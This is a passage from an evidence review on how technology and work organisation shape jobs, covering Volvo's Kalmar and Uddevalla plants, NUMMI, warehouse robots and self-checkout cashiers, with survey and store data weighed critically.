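| All | 21 | 1.14 | 1.06–1.23 |
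| Workers rated their own jobs | 13 | 1.18 | 1.06–1.32 |
| Job-exposure matrix | 7 | 1.06 | 0.99–1.13 |
| Under 75 per cent of those invited took part | 7 | 1.38 | 1.19–1.60 |
| At least 75 per cent took part | 7 | 1.09 | 0.99–1.20 |
| Heart attacks only | 11 | 1.08 | 1.00–1.15 |

The ratio is smaller in most cases where one would expect less bias. Three studies tested whether high demands and low autonomy did more harm together than their separate effects would predict, and none found that they did. In the Danish data, adjusting for education removed the link between strain at the start of the study and later heart attacks.

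Bonde and colleagues point out that other errors lead studies to underestimate the effect of job strain. A job-exposure matrix treats everyone in an occupation alike, which tends to hide real effects. Most studies measured strain only once. People whose health suffers may leave strained jobs before a study begins. Nearly all the studies also counted a job as strained if its demands were above the median and its autonomy below it, so a moderately busy clerk could fall into the same group as someone on a fast assembly line. When the Danish researchers compared more extreme scores, the ratio for heart attacks rose from 1.07 to 1.24, though again only before they adjusted for education.

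The cohorts provide limited evidence about machine pacing because they drew their members mostly from whole populations or from mixed and white-collar workforces, including British civil servants and Finnish public employees. Only one of the 26 studies covered blue-collar workers alone, so the cohorts could have missed a risk specific to fast, machine-paced lines. Researchers have long called for trials in which employers change the work and then track heart disease, but nobody has completed a large one.

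## Factories and warehouses compared under different technology

Employers often change people's jobs without tracking heart disease, but researchers have sometimes recorded what happened to attitudes, absence and output. A new machine nearly always arrives with a new division of tasks and new rules about pace and supervision, and surveys of whole occupations can't settle which of these workers may be reacting to. To separate the effects, researchers need to compare workplaces that use similar machines in different ways, or different machines under the same management. No one assigned workers or sites at random in any of the best-known cases, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how each comparison came about.

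### An automated engine plant in Detroit

In the 1950s American car makers began to install transfer machines, which carry an engine block from one cutting tool to the next without a worker touching it. In *Automation in the automobile industry*, first published in 1958, Faunce (1968) describes interviews with 125 workers at such a plant in Detroit, who had done similar work in older plants. They now had less lifting to do, but they talked to workmates less because the stations stood further apart and the machines needed constant attention. They also saw more of their foremen.

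Each man compared two jobs he had held, so differences in temperament between people do not affect the comparison. But the men had also changed building, workmates and foreman, and they described their old jobs from memory. The distance between stations was a result of the machinery. The closer supervision was not a necessary result, and management presumably added it because a stoppage now cost much more.

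### Longer jobs at Volvo's Kalmar plant

By the 1970s, boredom on assembly lines, and the quitting and absence that went with it, had led some employers to reorganise the work. *An Experiment in Work Satisfaction* (Scientific American, 1975) describes one such experiment in a Swedish plant. A weakness of single-plant trials is that workers who know they are in an experiment may respond to the attention as much as to the new arrangement. Volvo went further and built whole factories around reorganised work, and these factories had to run for years under ordinary commercial pressure.

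*Enriching Production* (Sandberg, 1995) collects studies of Volvo's Kalmar and Uddevalla factories. Some of the contributors had helped to design Uddevalla, so their enthusiasm should be discounted a little. Volvo's motive was practical, since by 1969 its main plant, Torslanda in Gothenburg, had trouble finding enough workers, and wildcat strikes followed.

At Kalmar, which opened in 1974, each car rode on its own low carrier, which followed magnetic tracks in the floor. About twenty teams each fitted one part of the car, and a worker's task lasted 15 to 40 minutes. Small stocks of waiting cars between the teams, called buffers, were supposed to let a team work ahead and then rest. Some teams could also move a car into a side bay, or dock, and work on it while it stood still.

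A central computer controlled the carriers, however, and the cars had to stay in a fixed order, so the buffers never gave the teams the freedom the designers had intended. An evaluation in 1976 found that Kalmar was about as efficient as Torslanda and had achieved many of the intended improvements in working conditions. By 1984 it needed 25 per cent fewer hours per car than Torslanda, but the work had become more intense, and Volvo abolished the docks that year. The carriers had not changed, but Christian Berggren, who evaluated both factories, writes that managers had by then turned from motivating the workers to using the carriers to speed them up.

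From 1988 managers moved in the opposite direction. In 1987 the workers in one department, who fitted brake pipes, pedals and cables, worked in pairs and had about four minutes for each car. By 1992 each assembler did all of the department's work on a car alone, in about 65 minutes, and checked their own work. The carriers and the layout had hardly changed, so the comparison comes close to a clean test of work organisation. According to Thomas Sandberg, who did field research at the plant, faults fell by 90 per cent, and the department managed with fewer people without working faster.

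Two other departments show the limits of reorganisation. In one, men installed the engine and transmission with their arms above their heads, and injuries were common. Volvo lengthened the task from a few minutes to 15 or 20, which helped very little. In 1990 it put in stationary docks and equipment that tilted the car, and job injuries almost disappeared. In the door department, longer tasks alone left injuries as high as before, and new ones stopped only when each worker got a fixture that could raise, lower and tilt the door. The physical strain of the work depended on the equipment itself, while workers' freedom depended mostly on how managers used it.

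Volvo changed these departments one at a time, without a comparison group. Over the same period Sweden went from a labour shortage into a deep recession, which would have reduced quitting and absence in any case. Workers afraid of losing their jobs may also have reported fewer injuries. The recession is much less likely to explain a fall in faults.

### Whole cars at Uddevalla

At Uddevalla, which opened in 1989, Volvo abandoned the line altogether. Forty-eight teams of seven to ten people worked side by side, and each team built complete cars. A worker's cycle lasted between an hour and a half and three and a half hours, whereas the original plan was for about 700 people to work in sequence, each repeating a two-minute task. The teams had no supervisor, chose their own new members and rotated the role of spokesperson. Workers' pay rose as they learned more.

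Psychologists had often assumed that an assembler couldn't learn more than a few minutes of work. The engineers made longer jobs easier to learn by grouping parts by their function in the car, and computers helped prepare a kit of parts for each vehicle. Within the plant, teams with cycles of an hour and a half were no more productive than teams with cycles of three and a half hours. Two women who together built a whole car every day were among the most consistently productive.

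Assembly at Uddevalla took 70 hours per car in the first year, 59 by late 1990 and 36 in the second half of October 1992. For that month, Åke Sandberg, the book's editor, gives 32.8 hours of manual work plus 6 of office work at Uddevalla, against 42 hours at Torslanda. The two factories were therefore roughly level after three years in which Uddevalla had trained a new workforce in a new method. American buyers also made fewer complaints about Uddevalla's cars in 1992, with 124 per hundred cars compared with 144 for Torslanda's.

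The evidence on well-being is weaker than the plant's reputation suggests. Paul Adler and Robert Cole, two American researchers who visited in 1991, report that sick leave averaged about 12 per cent in 1990 and long-term disability another 10 per cent. They say the total was half of Torslanda's, but Berggren says the difference between the plants was not very significant. Both plants had the same sick-pay rules, so this comparison is fairer than one with a factory abroad.

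When Volvo surveyed satisfaction across its plants in 1992, Uddevalla's scores were in a similar range to Torslanda's. Management blamed the workers' high expectations. That may be partly right, since people who had come for a new kind of car factory would judge it more strictly than people who had come for a wage. But managers could explain any disappointing score this way. Medbo and Wänström, in *Operators' Work Situation in Volvo Uddevalla*, conclude that the design gave workers good opportunities, that Volvo never fully used them, and that leaders who understood the system would have significantly improved both output and well-being. Lars Medbo had helped to design the plant, so one would expect him to blame its management rather than its design.

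People applied to work at Uddevalla, and Volvo had chosen the town, so the gap between Uddevalla and Torslanda reflects place, age and hiring as well as the work itself. The lack of a gap in satisfaction has the same problem, because Torslanda's unhappiest workers had been leaving for decades, while Uddevalla's workforce was new.

### Why Volvo closed both plants

In November 1992 Volvo announced that it would close the two factories, and it shut Uddevalla in 1993 and Kalmar in 1994. Nissan's personnel director in Britain saw this as the triumph of lean production. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had given that name to Toyota's methods of keeping little stock, using short standardised tasks and constantly making small improvements. They had already dismissed Uddevalla as nostalgia for craft work.

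Volvo, however, said it closed the plants because its sales of large cars had fallen by almost 30 per cent in three years and it had too many factories. Kalmar and Uddevalla were small and had no body or paint shops, and the company expected to save 350 million kronor a year by closing them. Berggren objects that 100 million of this came from accounting changes and that much of the rest was doubtful. Uddevalla's representatives in Volvo's study group put the saving from closing their plant at only 50 million, though they had an interest in a low figure. Even Adler and Cole, who thought Uddevalla an inferior system, agree that poor performance was not why Volvo closed the plants.

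Politics inside the company also contributed to the closures. Renault, then Volvo's largest shareholder, pressed for cuts. The unions in Gothenburg, where thousands of jobs had already gone, sided with the managers who wanted to concentrate production there, and the labour representatives on Volvo's board voted for the closures. The closures are therefore weak evidence about whether long work cycles can compete, but they are more useful for understanding why a company pays for better jobs. Volvo had built both plants when Swedish unemployment was very low and few people would work on a line. By 1992 unemployment was rising fast, and Volvo no longer had trouble filling jobs at Torslanda.

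Uddevalla later reopened to build small numbers of special models. By 2007 it used a flow system rather than whole-car assembly. Volvo Cars gave low volumes as the reason when it announced the end of production there in 2013.

### NUMMI, where the line stayed

In the reverse case, a factory kept short cycles and changed almost everything around them. Many people considered the plant in Fremont, California, General Motors' worst. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods, describes frequent strikes, sabotage and absence routinely above 20 per cent. General Motors closed the plant in 1982. It reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, a joint venture that Toyota managed. About 85 per cent of the workers had been laid off from the old plant, and they kept their union.

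Toyota kept the assembly line, and each worker repeated a cycle of about sixty seconds, but workers now designed the tasks themselves. Teams of four or five learned to time their own jobs with a stopwatch, compared different ways of doing them and wrote down the best. Managers and engineers had to accept the result, and everyone on every shift did the job in exactly that way until somebody proposed a better one. Adler and Cole call this "democratic Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor, the engineer who wanted managers to find the one best way to do each task and impose it. The union also had a say in matters such as lay-offs and schedules, and it negotiated a fairer way to choose team leaders after workers complained of favouritism.

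In 1986 NUMMI needed 20.8 hours per car, compared with 43.1 at the old plant in 1978 and 40.7 at a comparable General Motors plant. Absence fell to about 3 per cent. In the company's own surveys, the share of workers who were satisfied or very satisfied rose from 76 per cent in 1987 to 90 per cent in 1991. Workers made over 10,000 suggestions in 1991, and the company adopted more than 80 per cent of them.

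This is unusually strong evidence that management matters, because the building, the union and most of the workers were the same. But most of the workers had been laid off for about two years, which would make anyone value a steady job, and the most embittered may not have applied. NUMMI was strict about absence, so its low absence rate partly reflects discipline. Toyota also brought in a different car, which may have been easier to build. There is no satisfaction survey from the old plant to compare with those from NUMMI.

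Adler and Cole used the two factories to argue that short, standardised tasks are better for learning.

| | Uddevalla | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Work cycle | 1½ to 3½ hours | about 60 seconds |
| Who decided the method | each team, loosely | teams in detail, with management's approval |
| Complaints per 100 cars, 1992 | 124 | 83 |
| Absence | about 22 per cent (1990) | about 3 per cent |
| Yearly turnover | about 6 per cent (1991) | similar |
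| Satisfaction | similar to Volvo's line plant | 90 per cent satisfied (1991) |

They argue that a fault in a sixty-second task is easy to find, and once a team has fixed it, other teams can copy the fix. In a two-hour task that everyone does a little differently, an improvement stays with the person who thought of it. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* and in his chapter for Sandberg, Berggren points out that Uddevalla was running at half its capacity, built a car that was harder to assemble, and was improving by about an hour per car every month when Volvo decided to close it. In its last months it also introduced a successful continuous improvement programme, in which team members visited other workshops to copy their methods. These points explain some of the gap in output but probably not all of it, since NUMMI's lead was large.

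Adler and Cole concede that they would rather work at Uddevalla and that NUMMI gave its workers less room to develop. They claim only that NUMMI's jobs were acceptable. The satisfaction figures can't settle which plant had the better jobs, because two companies in two countries ran separate surveys.

Berggren notes that Mazda's plant at Flat Rock, Michigan, had the same work design as NUMMI and also had a union, but a personnel manager there told him in 1993 that it had "a very unhappy workforce". Since both plants used the same written method, short cycles were more likely bearable at NUMMI because workers had influence over the method and the rest of the plant, though nobody has measured this influence in both places.

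### Before and after lean production

NUMMI opened as a new company, but employers more often bring lean production into a workplace that is already running. The organisational psychologist Sharon Parker studied such a case over three years at a British vehicle maker and published the results in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 2003. She surveyed 368 employees before and after the company introduced one of three practices: lean teams, a moving assembly line, or stricter written procedures for the flow of work.

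All three groups were worse off afterwards, and those who moved to assembly lines fared worst. They became less committed to the company and less confident that they could take on tasks beyond their own, and they reported more depression about their jobs. Parker traced at least part of the damage to losses the workers reported in autonomy, use of their skills and participation in decisions.

Following the same people is a stronger design than comparing two factories. However, the company decided which groups got which practice, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected their reactions. As in other surveys, workers who had left were missing, which probably hides some of the harm.

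Parker's results fit the rest of the evidence on cars quite well. Employees whose work was standardised further without a moving line also became worse off, so the harm did not come from machinery alone, though the line made it worse.

### Carts, conveyors and robots

Many sociologists of work conclude from cases like these that the machine matters less than how employers organise work around it. This conclusion is weakened because most of the evidence compares companies or periods that differ in many other ways. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) instead compares 16 warehouses that use different technology but belong to the same American online retailer, which Kowalski calls Sigma. Workers at all of them pick customers' orders from shelves and restock the shelves, under the same procedures and similar productivity standards.

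In five warehouses, workers choose their own route and pull carts that can weigh hundreds of pounds when full. In six, boxes travel past workers on conveyor belts. Five use collaborative robots, which work in the same space as people. Some are mobile robots, which resemble motorised carts and lead or follow a worker around the building. Others carry shelves to a worker who stays at a small station. Both kinds set the route, do the hauling and show workers how productive they are while they work. Sigma's staff estimated that a new picker could start working with robots after an hour's instruction, whereas the older methods took several weeks to learn.

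Kowalski's survey, carried out in late 2022 and mid-2023, received 1,506 complete responses from hourly workers. Between 52 and 58 per cent of those invited responded. The first three columns of the table give unadjusted averages. The last two give the difference from the cart sites, as a percentage of the full scale, after adjustment for pay, age, department, length of service and other factors.

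| Measure | Carts (309 workers) | Robots (624) | Conveyors (573) | Robots against carts | Conveyors against carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction (0–10) | 6.84 | 6.94 | 6.55 | −6.2 | −6.4 |
| Say over decisions (1–5) | 3.47 | 3.26 | 3.25 | −6.6 | −6.8 |
| Variety and learning (1–5) | 3.83 | 3.73 | 3.60 | −5.9 | −6.4 |
| Support from supervisor (0–5) | 3.47 | 3.59 | 3.35 | −3.5 | −3.4 |
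| Support from workmates (0–5) | 3.09 | 3.14 | 2.98 | −4.8 | −3.4 |
| Job security (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.58 | 3.55 | −6.9 | −6.7 |

After adjustment, workers in the robot sites were less satisfied than those in the cart sites and reported less autonomy and less support, though the gap in support from supervisors was only borderline. Their scores did not differ reliably from those in the conveyor sites, and the estimated gaps in support were too imprecise to support a conclusion. The effects are modest. A gap of six per cent of the scale is about 0.6 points of satisfaction out of ten, or a quarter of the usual spread between workers.

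The gap in autonomy appears in the unadjusted averages, but the gap in satisfaction appears only after adjustment. Before adjustment, workers at the robot sites were slightly more satisfied. They were also about four years older and earned 84 cents an hour more, and both are associated with higher satisfaction. Adjusting for such differences between workers changes the estimated satisfaction gap by only about 0.2 points. It changes by about another 0.5 points when Kowalski adjusts for when each site took the survey and whether it had joined a separate trial of problem-solving committees. That adjustment relies on only five cart sites and five robot sites, so the finding on autonomy is considerably firmer than the one on satisfaction.

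Sigma's leaders decided which warehouses got robots, without consulting workers and apparently for different reasons each time. Kowalski found no link between a site's technology and its size or headcount. Only 34 per cent of workers at the robot sites had been there before the robots arrived, and the results held when he excluded those workers. These facts make it less likely that Sigma sent robots to warehouses where workers were already unhappy. But nobody surveyed the robot sites before the robots arrived, so he treats his results as correlations.

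Two comparisons are more informative than the averages about what workers minded. In the cart sites, the people who used the carts reported heavier physical and mental demands than colleagues elsewhere in the building, yet they were more satisfied. The two kinds of robot rely on much the same technology but produced different jobs. Workers at the fixed stations reported less support from workmates (a gap of 6.8 per cent of the scale), less job security and more physical strain than those who walked about with the mobile robots. Their satisfaction was also lower, by almost 10 per cent of the scale, though that gap is of borderline statistical significance.

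Although the robots do the hauling, workers in the three kinds of warehouse were about equally likely to have energy left after a shift. Kowalski also cites research by Burtch and colleagues on Amazon's warehouses, where shelf-carrying robots reduced walking but were associated with more injuries from repeated movements.

Kowalski argues that because management, procedures and products were the same across the sites, the differences must come largely from the equipment. He adds that another employer might use the same robots to give workers more control, though he thinks this unlikely where managers buy them to save labour. Volvo's Kalmar plant suggests how much an employer can change jobs without changing the equipment. Managers there made jobs sixteen times longer using the same carriers, because the carriers left room for it. A picking station a few feet wide leaves much less room, and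 whoever orders the stations has decided most of the job before a local manager or a worker sees it.

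## Cashiers working beside self-checkout machines

The equipment shapes the job at a self-checkout, as it did in Kowalski's warehouses, but so do the customers, whom the shop doesn't train or pay and can't dismiss. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) use "pseudo-automation", from the title of their paper *Pseudo-Automation*, for machines that pass a worker's task to a customer instead of performing it. They interviewed 22 current and former American cashiers about the work that remains for staff.

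All 22 participants had spent at least a year with the machines and had also worked at an ordinary till in the same shop, so they could compare the two. Ten came through a worker-rights organisation and an online forum called Retail Hell. The researchers worried that these ten might be unusually hostile to the machines, so they recruited the other twelve through a Facebook advertisement, and heard much the same from both groups. Only two of the 22 had stopped working as cashiers, so the sample includes almost no one who left because of the machines. The MacArthur Foundation and the US National Science Foundation supported the work.

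### Rushes and lulls

A self-checkout attendant watches several customers at once, and nearly every conversation starts because something has gone wrong, whereas a cashier at an ordinary till serves one customer at a time and most sales go smoothly. One cashier at a large general store described running between machines to check ages and apply discounts while managers wanted customers to keep moving. The anti-theft sensors weigh whatever is in the bagging area, so a customer can stop the machine by shifting something.

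Attendants may have nothing to do between rushes. A cashier in rural Pennsylvania, where the mostly older customers avoided the machines, found the job boring most of the time and stressful when it got busy. People disagreed about whether this was better than a steady queue. A manager at a health-food shop thought most of his colleagues preferred the ordinary till because it kept them occupied. A former cashier at a home-improvement store liked the alternation because she could use the pauses to clean up and check the receipt rolls. Three others liked being able to stand there until somebody needed them. In Karasek's terms, an attendant can go from a passive job to a high-strain one within the hour, and a questionnaire about typical demands would put the job somewhere in between.

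*Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (2022), by the industry group ECR Retail Loss, surveyed 6,170 attendants at nine large retailers in Europe, the United States and Australia. Some 59 per cent usually worked alone, and of those, 38 per cent watched seven or more machines. A quarter of attendants said they could not monitor all their machines, and another 38 per cent could do so only when the shop was quiet. The share who could cope fell from 47 per cent of those with up to four machines to 26 per cent of those with nine or more. Training had also become shorter. In the group's 2011 survey, two thirds of attendants reported at least a day of training. In 2022, 28 per cent of those who had received any training reported that much.

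An obvious weakness of the survey is that the retailers passed the questionnaire to their own staff, so some attendants may have been careful about what they said. One company supplied half of the responses, so the percentages largely reflect that company. ECR Retail Loss also had an extra grant from Everseen, a technology vendor, though it's hard to see why either would want to exaggerate how badly attendants were coping.

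### Heavier loads at the ordinary till

Self-checkout also changes the work of cashiers who stay at the tills, because customers with only a few items use the machines and leave the cashiers with the full trolleys. Cashiers told Moradi and colleagues about long runs of lifting, scanning and bagging with nobody to help them pack. At some large stores, managers timed each sale while the next customer watched. Many of the cashiers therefore found it easier to staff the machines, where customers did their own lifting, than the till.

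If a shop replaces most of its tills with self-checkout machines, cashiers can no longer alternate between the two. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, warns that self-checkout makes it harder for staff to vary their work by rotating between roles. The foundation also sees an advantage in cashless payment, because it gives managers less reason to accuse staff of mistakes or theft.

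### Comparing oneself with the machine

While *Pseudo-Automation* is mostly about tasks, *All too human* (2022) is about how cashiers came to see their abilities after a European supermarket chain, given the pseudonym BigGrocery, put self-checkouts next to its ordinary tills. Cashiers there worked at the tills on some days and at the self-checkouts on others. One of the study's authors, who had been a student cashier, interviewed 13 cashiers in French for an average of 110 minutes each. The study names no funder, and its authors declared no conflict of interest.

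Before the machines came, cashiers compared themselves with one another, and it was always possible to do better than a colleague. Afterwards they compared themselves with a machine that never got tired or gave the wrong change. Eight of the 13 said the machine had the qualities of the ideal worker. Clémence said she was faster than she had been in the early 1990s and never made mistakes with the money, yet she felt she was working poorly. Simon had thought that a cashier whose till was two euros out once a month was a good cashier, but he stopped thinking so when he compared that record with the machine's.

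Simon also noticed that the comparison was unfair. A customer who makes a mistake at the machine calls for help and waits patiently, but the same customer grumbles when a cashier scans something twice. Managers added to the pressure. When Stéphanie told her manager that two eyes were not enough for four machines, the manager replied that she needed glasses. Cashiers had taken pride in knowing customers' names, joking with them and asking after their children, but some now felt that this distracted them from scanning.

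Not every cashier reacted this way. An older cashier said that students, who saw the work as a quick little job, tended to like the new arrangement. Mathieu, who had already left a factory when new machinery reduced the need for workers, expected to move on again and was not very worried.

The interview itself may have contributed to some of these feelings. The researchers asked directly about the ideal worker and about the cashiers' sense of their own value, which invites comparisons that people might not otherwise make. The cashiers were also looking back ten years or more, and people often remember an earlier stage of a job fondly. But the complaint is specific enough to take seriously. If customers and managers start to judge a cashier by the speed of the machine beside her, her job has become worse even if her own till and tasks haven't changed.

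### Policing customers

Attendants are supposed to help customers and to watch them for theft, and the two roles conflict. A grocery cashier told Moradi and colleagues that a customer had called her over to remove the wrong kind of lemons from the bill. She saw two unpaid items in the customer's bag and asked about them, and the customer swore at her. She also suspected that some thieves worked in pairs, with one setting off an alert to distract the attendant from the other. Shops mostly told staff not to intervene because of the danger, but attendants were still present when thefts happened.

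Cashiers had worked out ways to avoid accusing anybody of theft. Staff at the health-food shop would run after a customer who had left without paying and blame the machine, saying that the card hadn't gone through, whether or not they believed it. Another tactic was to offer a suspected thief so much help that the person gave up. A worker at a home-improvement store said that staff had recovered quite a few carts of expensive goods this way, after people abandoned them near the exit.

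Attendants can blame the machine only while everyone believes it is often wrong. Moradi and colleagues point out that better detection could therefore make the job more confrontational. If customers trust the alert, an attendant who responds to it is accusing the customer.

Unia, Switzerland's largest trade union, commissioned researchers at the University of Bern to examine how self-checkout affected sales staff's working conditions, health and view of their occupation. Funke and Büchler (2018) presented the research at the union's retail conference in *Die Auswirkungen von Self-Checkout und Self-Scanning auf die Arbeitsbedingungen*. According to Swissinfo's *Self-checkouts increase employee workload and stress*, staff had to do more security work and often dealt with aggressive customers. Unia said they had too little training for this because the shops had hired them as salespeople. Women,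 who made up about two thirds of the workforce, were the most affected. Unia used the study to demand better pay, more training and shifts of at most three hours at the machines instead of eight. In the ECR Retail Loss survey, a third of attendants normally worked at self-checkouts for longer than three hours before a break or another task.

*Workers in Transition* (Andrejevic and Podkalicka, 2025) is based on interviews that Monash University researchers held with 30 shop and warehouse workers in Australia in 2022 and 2023. The Research Council of Norway paid for the study. The SDA, the Australian union for retail, fast-food and warehouse workers, supported the research and commented on a draft, and 16 of the interviewees were affiliated with it. One attendant's fitness tracker recorded five kilometres in an eight-hour shift, all within an area of 19 by 30 floor tiles. The attendant got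 no extra help at Christmas or Easter. Experienced staff said that contact with customers had shrunk to fixing faults and preventing theft. Others complained that the screens changed so often that colleagues with only one or two shifts a week could not keep up. The report doesn't give the number of people who made each complaint. Some interviewees welcomed the cameras because they felt safer.

The retailers' own group found much the same as research backed by unions, which presumably hope to find problems they can bargain over. Of the more than 4,500 attendants who answered its question about violence and verbal abuse, 32 per cent said such incidents happened at least weekly in their self-checkout area. Among those who worked there every day, the figure was 44 per cent. Only 11 per cent said it never happened. The question covered both swearing and assault, so the answers don't show how often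 anybody got hurt. Attendants with more machines reported more incidents, perhaps because customers waited longer for help, though busy shops in rough areas may also have more machines.

The groups differ over what to do. Unia wanted shorter shifts and higher wages. ECR Retail Loss also recommended more supervision, along with better alerts, layouts and machines. When attendants were asked which one measure would reduce losses most, 37 per cent chose more staff and 16 per cent chose better-designed machines.

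### Are shops with self-checkout short of staff?

The best figures on staffing come from the Shift Project, an American survey programme run by Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett. A grant from the National Institute on Aging supported its 2024 brief on self-checkout, by Eom and Schneider. The project recruits through Facebook and Instagram advertisements aimed at workers at large retail and food-service companies, and offers one respondent a $500 gift card as a prize. Employers aren't involved, so workers can be franker than in the ECR Retail Loss survey. But nobody knows how the people who click on such an advertisement differ from those who don't. Weighting the answers to match the age, sex, ethnicity and education of the real workforce made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for grievances, which might make someone more likely to click.

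The project asked workers how often there were too few people to get all the work done. In stores with self-checkout, 29 per cent said "always", compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. The shares who said either "always" or "often" were 61 and 52 per cent. These figures come from 14,778 workers and are adjusted for differences in age, sex, ethnicity, education, marital status, union coverage, length of service, wages, schedules and sick pay.

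Workers in stores with self-checkout were also 14 per cent more likely to say that customers rarely or never treated them with respect, and 12 per cent more likely to say that customers often or always bullied them. Both are relative differences, so the absolute differences are smaller. Judging by the brief's other figures, about 15 in every 100 workers say that customers rarely or never respect them, so 14 per cent more means roughly two extra workers in every 100.

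Eom and Schneider suggest that the machines lead to understaffing, which makes customers angry. Customers do seem to be ruder where staff are scarce: 26 per cent of workers in always-understaffed stores reported little or no respect, against 12 per cent in other stores. But understaffing explains less than half of the gap in disrespect between stores with and without self-checkout. If self-checkout puts six more workers in every 100 into an always-understaffed store, and each is 14 percentage points more likely to meet disrespect, that adds less than one disrespected worker in 100. The rest would have to come from faulty machines, from policing customers, or from differences between shops that have nothing to do with self-checkout.

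Such differences are the main reason to treat these findings as correlations. The controls that Eom and Schneider list cover the worker and the terms of the job, but not the employer or the type of shop. Self-checkout was far less common in food service (18 per cent of workers had it in their workplace) and clothing (5 per cent) than in grocery stores, so the comparison is partly between supermarkets and restaurants. Staffing also varies widely between employers. At the grocer Trader Joe's, 3 per cent of workers called their store always understaffed, compared with 47 per cent at the pharmacy chain CVS, and chains that keep staffing thin might be more likely to buy the machines.

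Staff shortages may even lead stores to install self-checkouts, rather than result from them. In Germany, Euro Security's *Every 18th checkout is a self-service checkout* (2025) quotes an expert at the retail institute EHI as saying that staff shortages have sped up the spread of self-checkout. Moradi and colleagues interviewed the manager of a convenience store on an American military base who had asked to replace a third employee who had retired. He got a self-checkout instead, which the general manager jokingly called his third employee. His store would appear in the survey as understaffed and equipped with self-checkout, although the staff shortage came before the machine.

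### Till records from a Korean chain

A before-and-after comparison deals with some of these problems. Kim, Kwon and colleagues, in *From Human Cashiers to Machine* (2025), used daily records from 20 office-supplies stores in South Korea from January 2021 to May 2023. Three stores installed self-checkout, on different dates between January 2022 and February 2023, and the other 17 did not. The researchers measured how much each outcome changed in the three stores and subtracted the change over the same days in the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of fixed differences between stores and of events, such as national holidays, that affect every store alike. It assumes that, without self-checkout, outcomes in the three stores would have changed by the same amount as in the others.

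| At the staffed tills, per store and day | Change after self-checkout |
|---|---|
| Sales transactions | −15.9% |
| Average value of a transaction | +7.4% |
| Cashiers who rang up at least one sale | −4.1% |
| Transactions per cashier | −9.9% |

The average store had 2.6 cashiers a day, each of whom handled about 82 transactions. The changes amount to one fewer cashier on about one day in nine, and about eight fewer transactions a day for each cashier. These figures don't quite fit together, since 15.9 per cent fewer transactions spread over 4.1 per cent fewer cashiers should mean about 12 per cent fewer each, or about ten a day.

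Most of the relief came at peak times, when it was most useful. Transactions per cashier fell by 11.5 per cent at the peak but did not change at quiet times, because the stores cut the number of cashiers by more then (5.7 per cent, against 2.9 per cent at the peak). The rise in the average transaction is also consistent with American cashiers' accounts of customers with small purchases going to the machines.

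This evidence comes from only three stores and about 580 days of trading with the machines, so a new manager at one store could have shifted the result. When the researchers matched the adopting stores' records one-to-one with similar records from the other stores, the fall in the number of cashiers disappeared, but transactions per cashier still fell. The paper's abstract reports fewer cashiers, while its conclusion says that employment held steady. The conclusion also states that self-checkout improved job satisfaction, but a page later Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no information about employees' experiences.

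A bigger problem is that the records count as cashiers only people who ring up sales at a staffed till. They omit anyone who supervises the self-checkout machines all day, and they count someone who does so for half the day as one cashier with half the usual number of sales. Some of the apparent fall in workload may therefore be work that shifted from staffed tills to supervising the machines.

### Theft losses and retailers' second thoughts

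Retailers have studied how self-checkout machines affect "shrink", the trade's word for stock lost through theft or error, much more closely than how they affect staff. *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss* (Beck, 2011) drew on retailers' case studies and a survey of employees, and argued that the data available then suggested little effect on losses. By 2018 the evidence had changed. According to ECR Retail Loss' *Self Checkout*, for every 1 per cent of a store's sales that goes through the machines, losses rise by at least 0.01 per cent of sales. A store with half its sales at self-checkout would lose at least an extra half a per cent of its sales. The group has described this as a 30 per cent increase in losses in one publication and a 77 per cent increase in another, apparently because it assumed different levels of normal loss.

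In June 2026 Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, published a larger study, commissioned by ECR Retail Loss and using data from 39 retailers. According to the university, 54 per cent of transactions in stores with self-checkout now go through the machines, and losses rose by an average of 22 per cent in the first year after a store installed them. The Grocer reports that losses were 33 per cent higher in stores with the machines than in those without.

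The Grocer attributes the 22 per cent to theft, but the figure covers all losses, including honest mistakes. The retailers could not tell theft from mistakes, and their estimates of the share due to theft ran from 6 to 80 per cent. The Grocer says that losses at self-checkout have grown as a share of store sales since 2018, while Convenience Store says that total losses are no higher than in 2018. Both could be true if retailers have reduced other kinds of loss.

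Hopkins's figures may help explain why so many attendants work alone. Customers fail to scan something in between 1 and 4.8 per cent of transactions, at an average cost to the shop of €2.50. If one attendant's machines serve 100 customers an hour, missed scans would cost the shop between €2.50 and €12 an hour, which is hardly enough to pay a second attendant even if she caught every one. Customers who leave without paying for anything cost the shop more, an average of €88 each time, but they are much rarer.

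When a self-checkout machine asks customers to check or rescan an item, more than 80 per cent of them correct the mistake themselves. That probably helps attendants too, because they don't have to step in. Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout's shrink problem persists, report says* (2026) also lists active staff supervision among the promising remedies for shrink, alongside exit gates and cameras.

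Target, Walmart, Safeway and Dollar General have instead cut back on self-checkout in some of their stores. Moradi and colleagues report that retailers often blamed theft and other losses, whereas Eom and Schneider report that they mainly cited customer satisfaction. Madison (2025) argues in a trade column, *Shrink Broke Self-Checkout*, that the technology was sound, but that the chains used it on a scale that required perfect behaviour from customers and perfect supervision from staff. The British grocer Booths removed the machines from nearly all its shops because customers wanted to deal with people, according to Business Report's *Retail's tech takeover*. Santiago Gallino of the Wharton business school warns in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Self-checkout a Failed Experiment* that shops will lose customers if they understaff their tills and push people towards the machines, especially if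 prices don't fall.

None of these retailers gave cashiers' working conditions as a reason for cutting back on self-checkout, so the cutbacks are evidence about profits and customers, and only indirectly about jobs. They are also not the general trend. In Germany, the number of self-checkouts more than doubled in the two years to 2025, and more than 11,000 shops now offer customers some way to scan items themselves.

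### Why cashiers and store records disagree

The Korean records show each cashier serving fewer people, while many of the American, Swiss and Australian workers describe more pressure. Part of the explanation is that the shops differ. For example, an office-supplies store doesn't sell beer or weigh loose fruit. In the ECR Retail Loss survey, mostly of grocery staff, 62 per cent of attendants said age checks came up many times an hour, and 56 per cent said the same of alerts from the weighing sensors.

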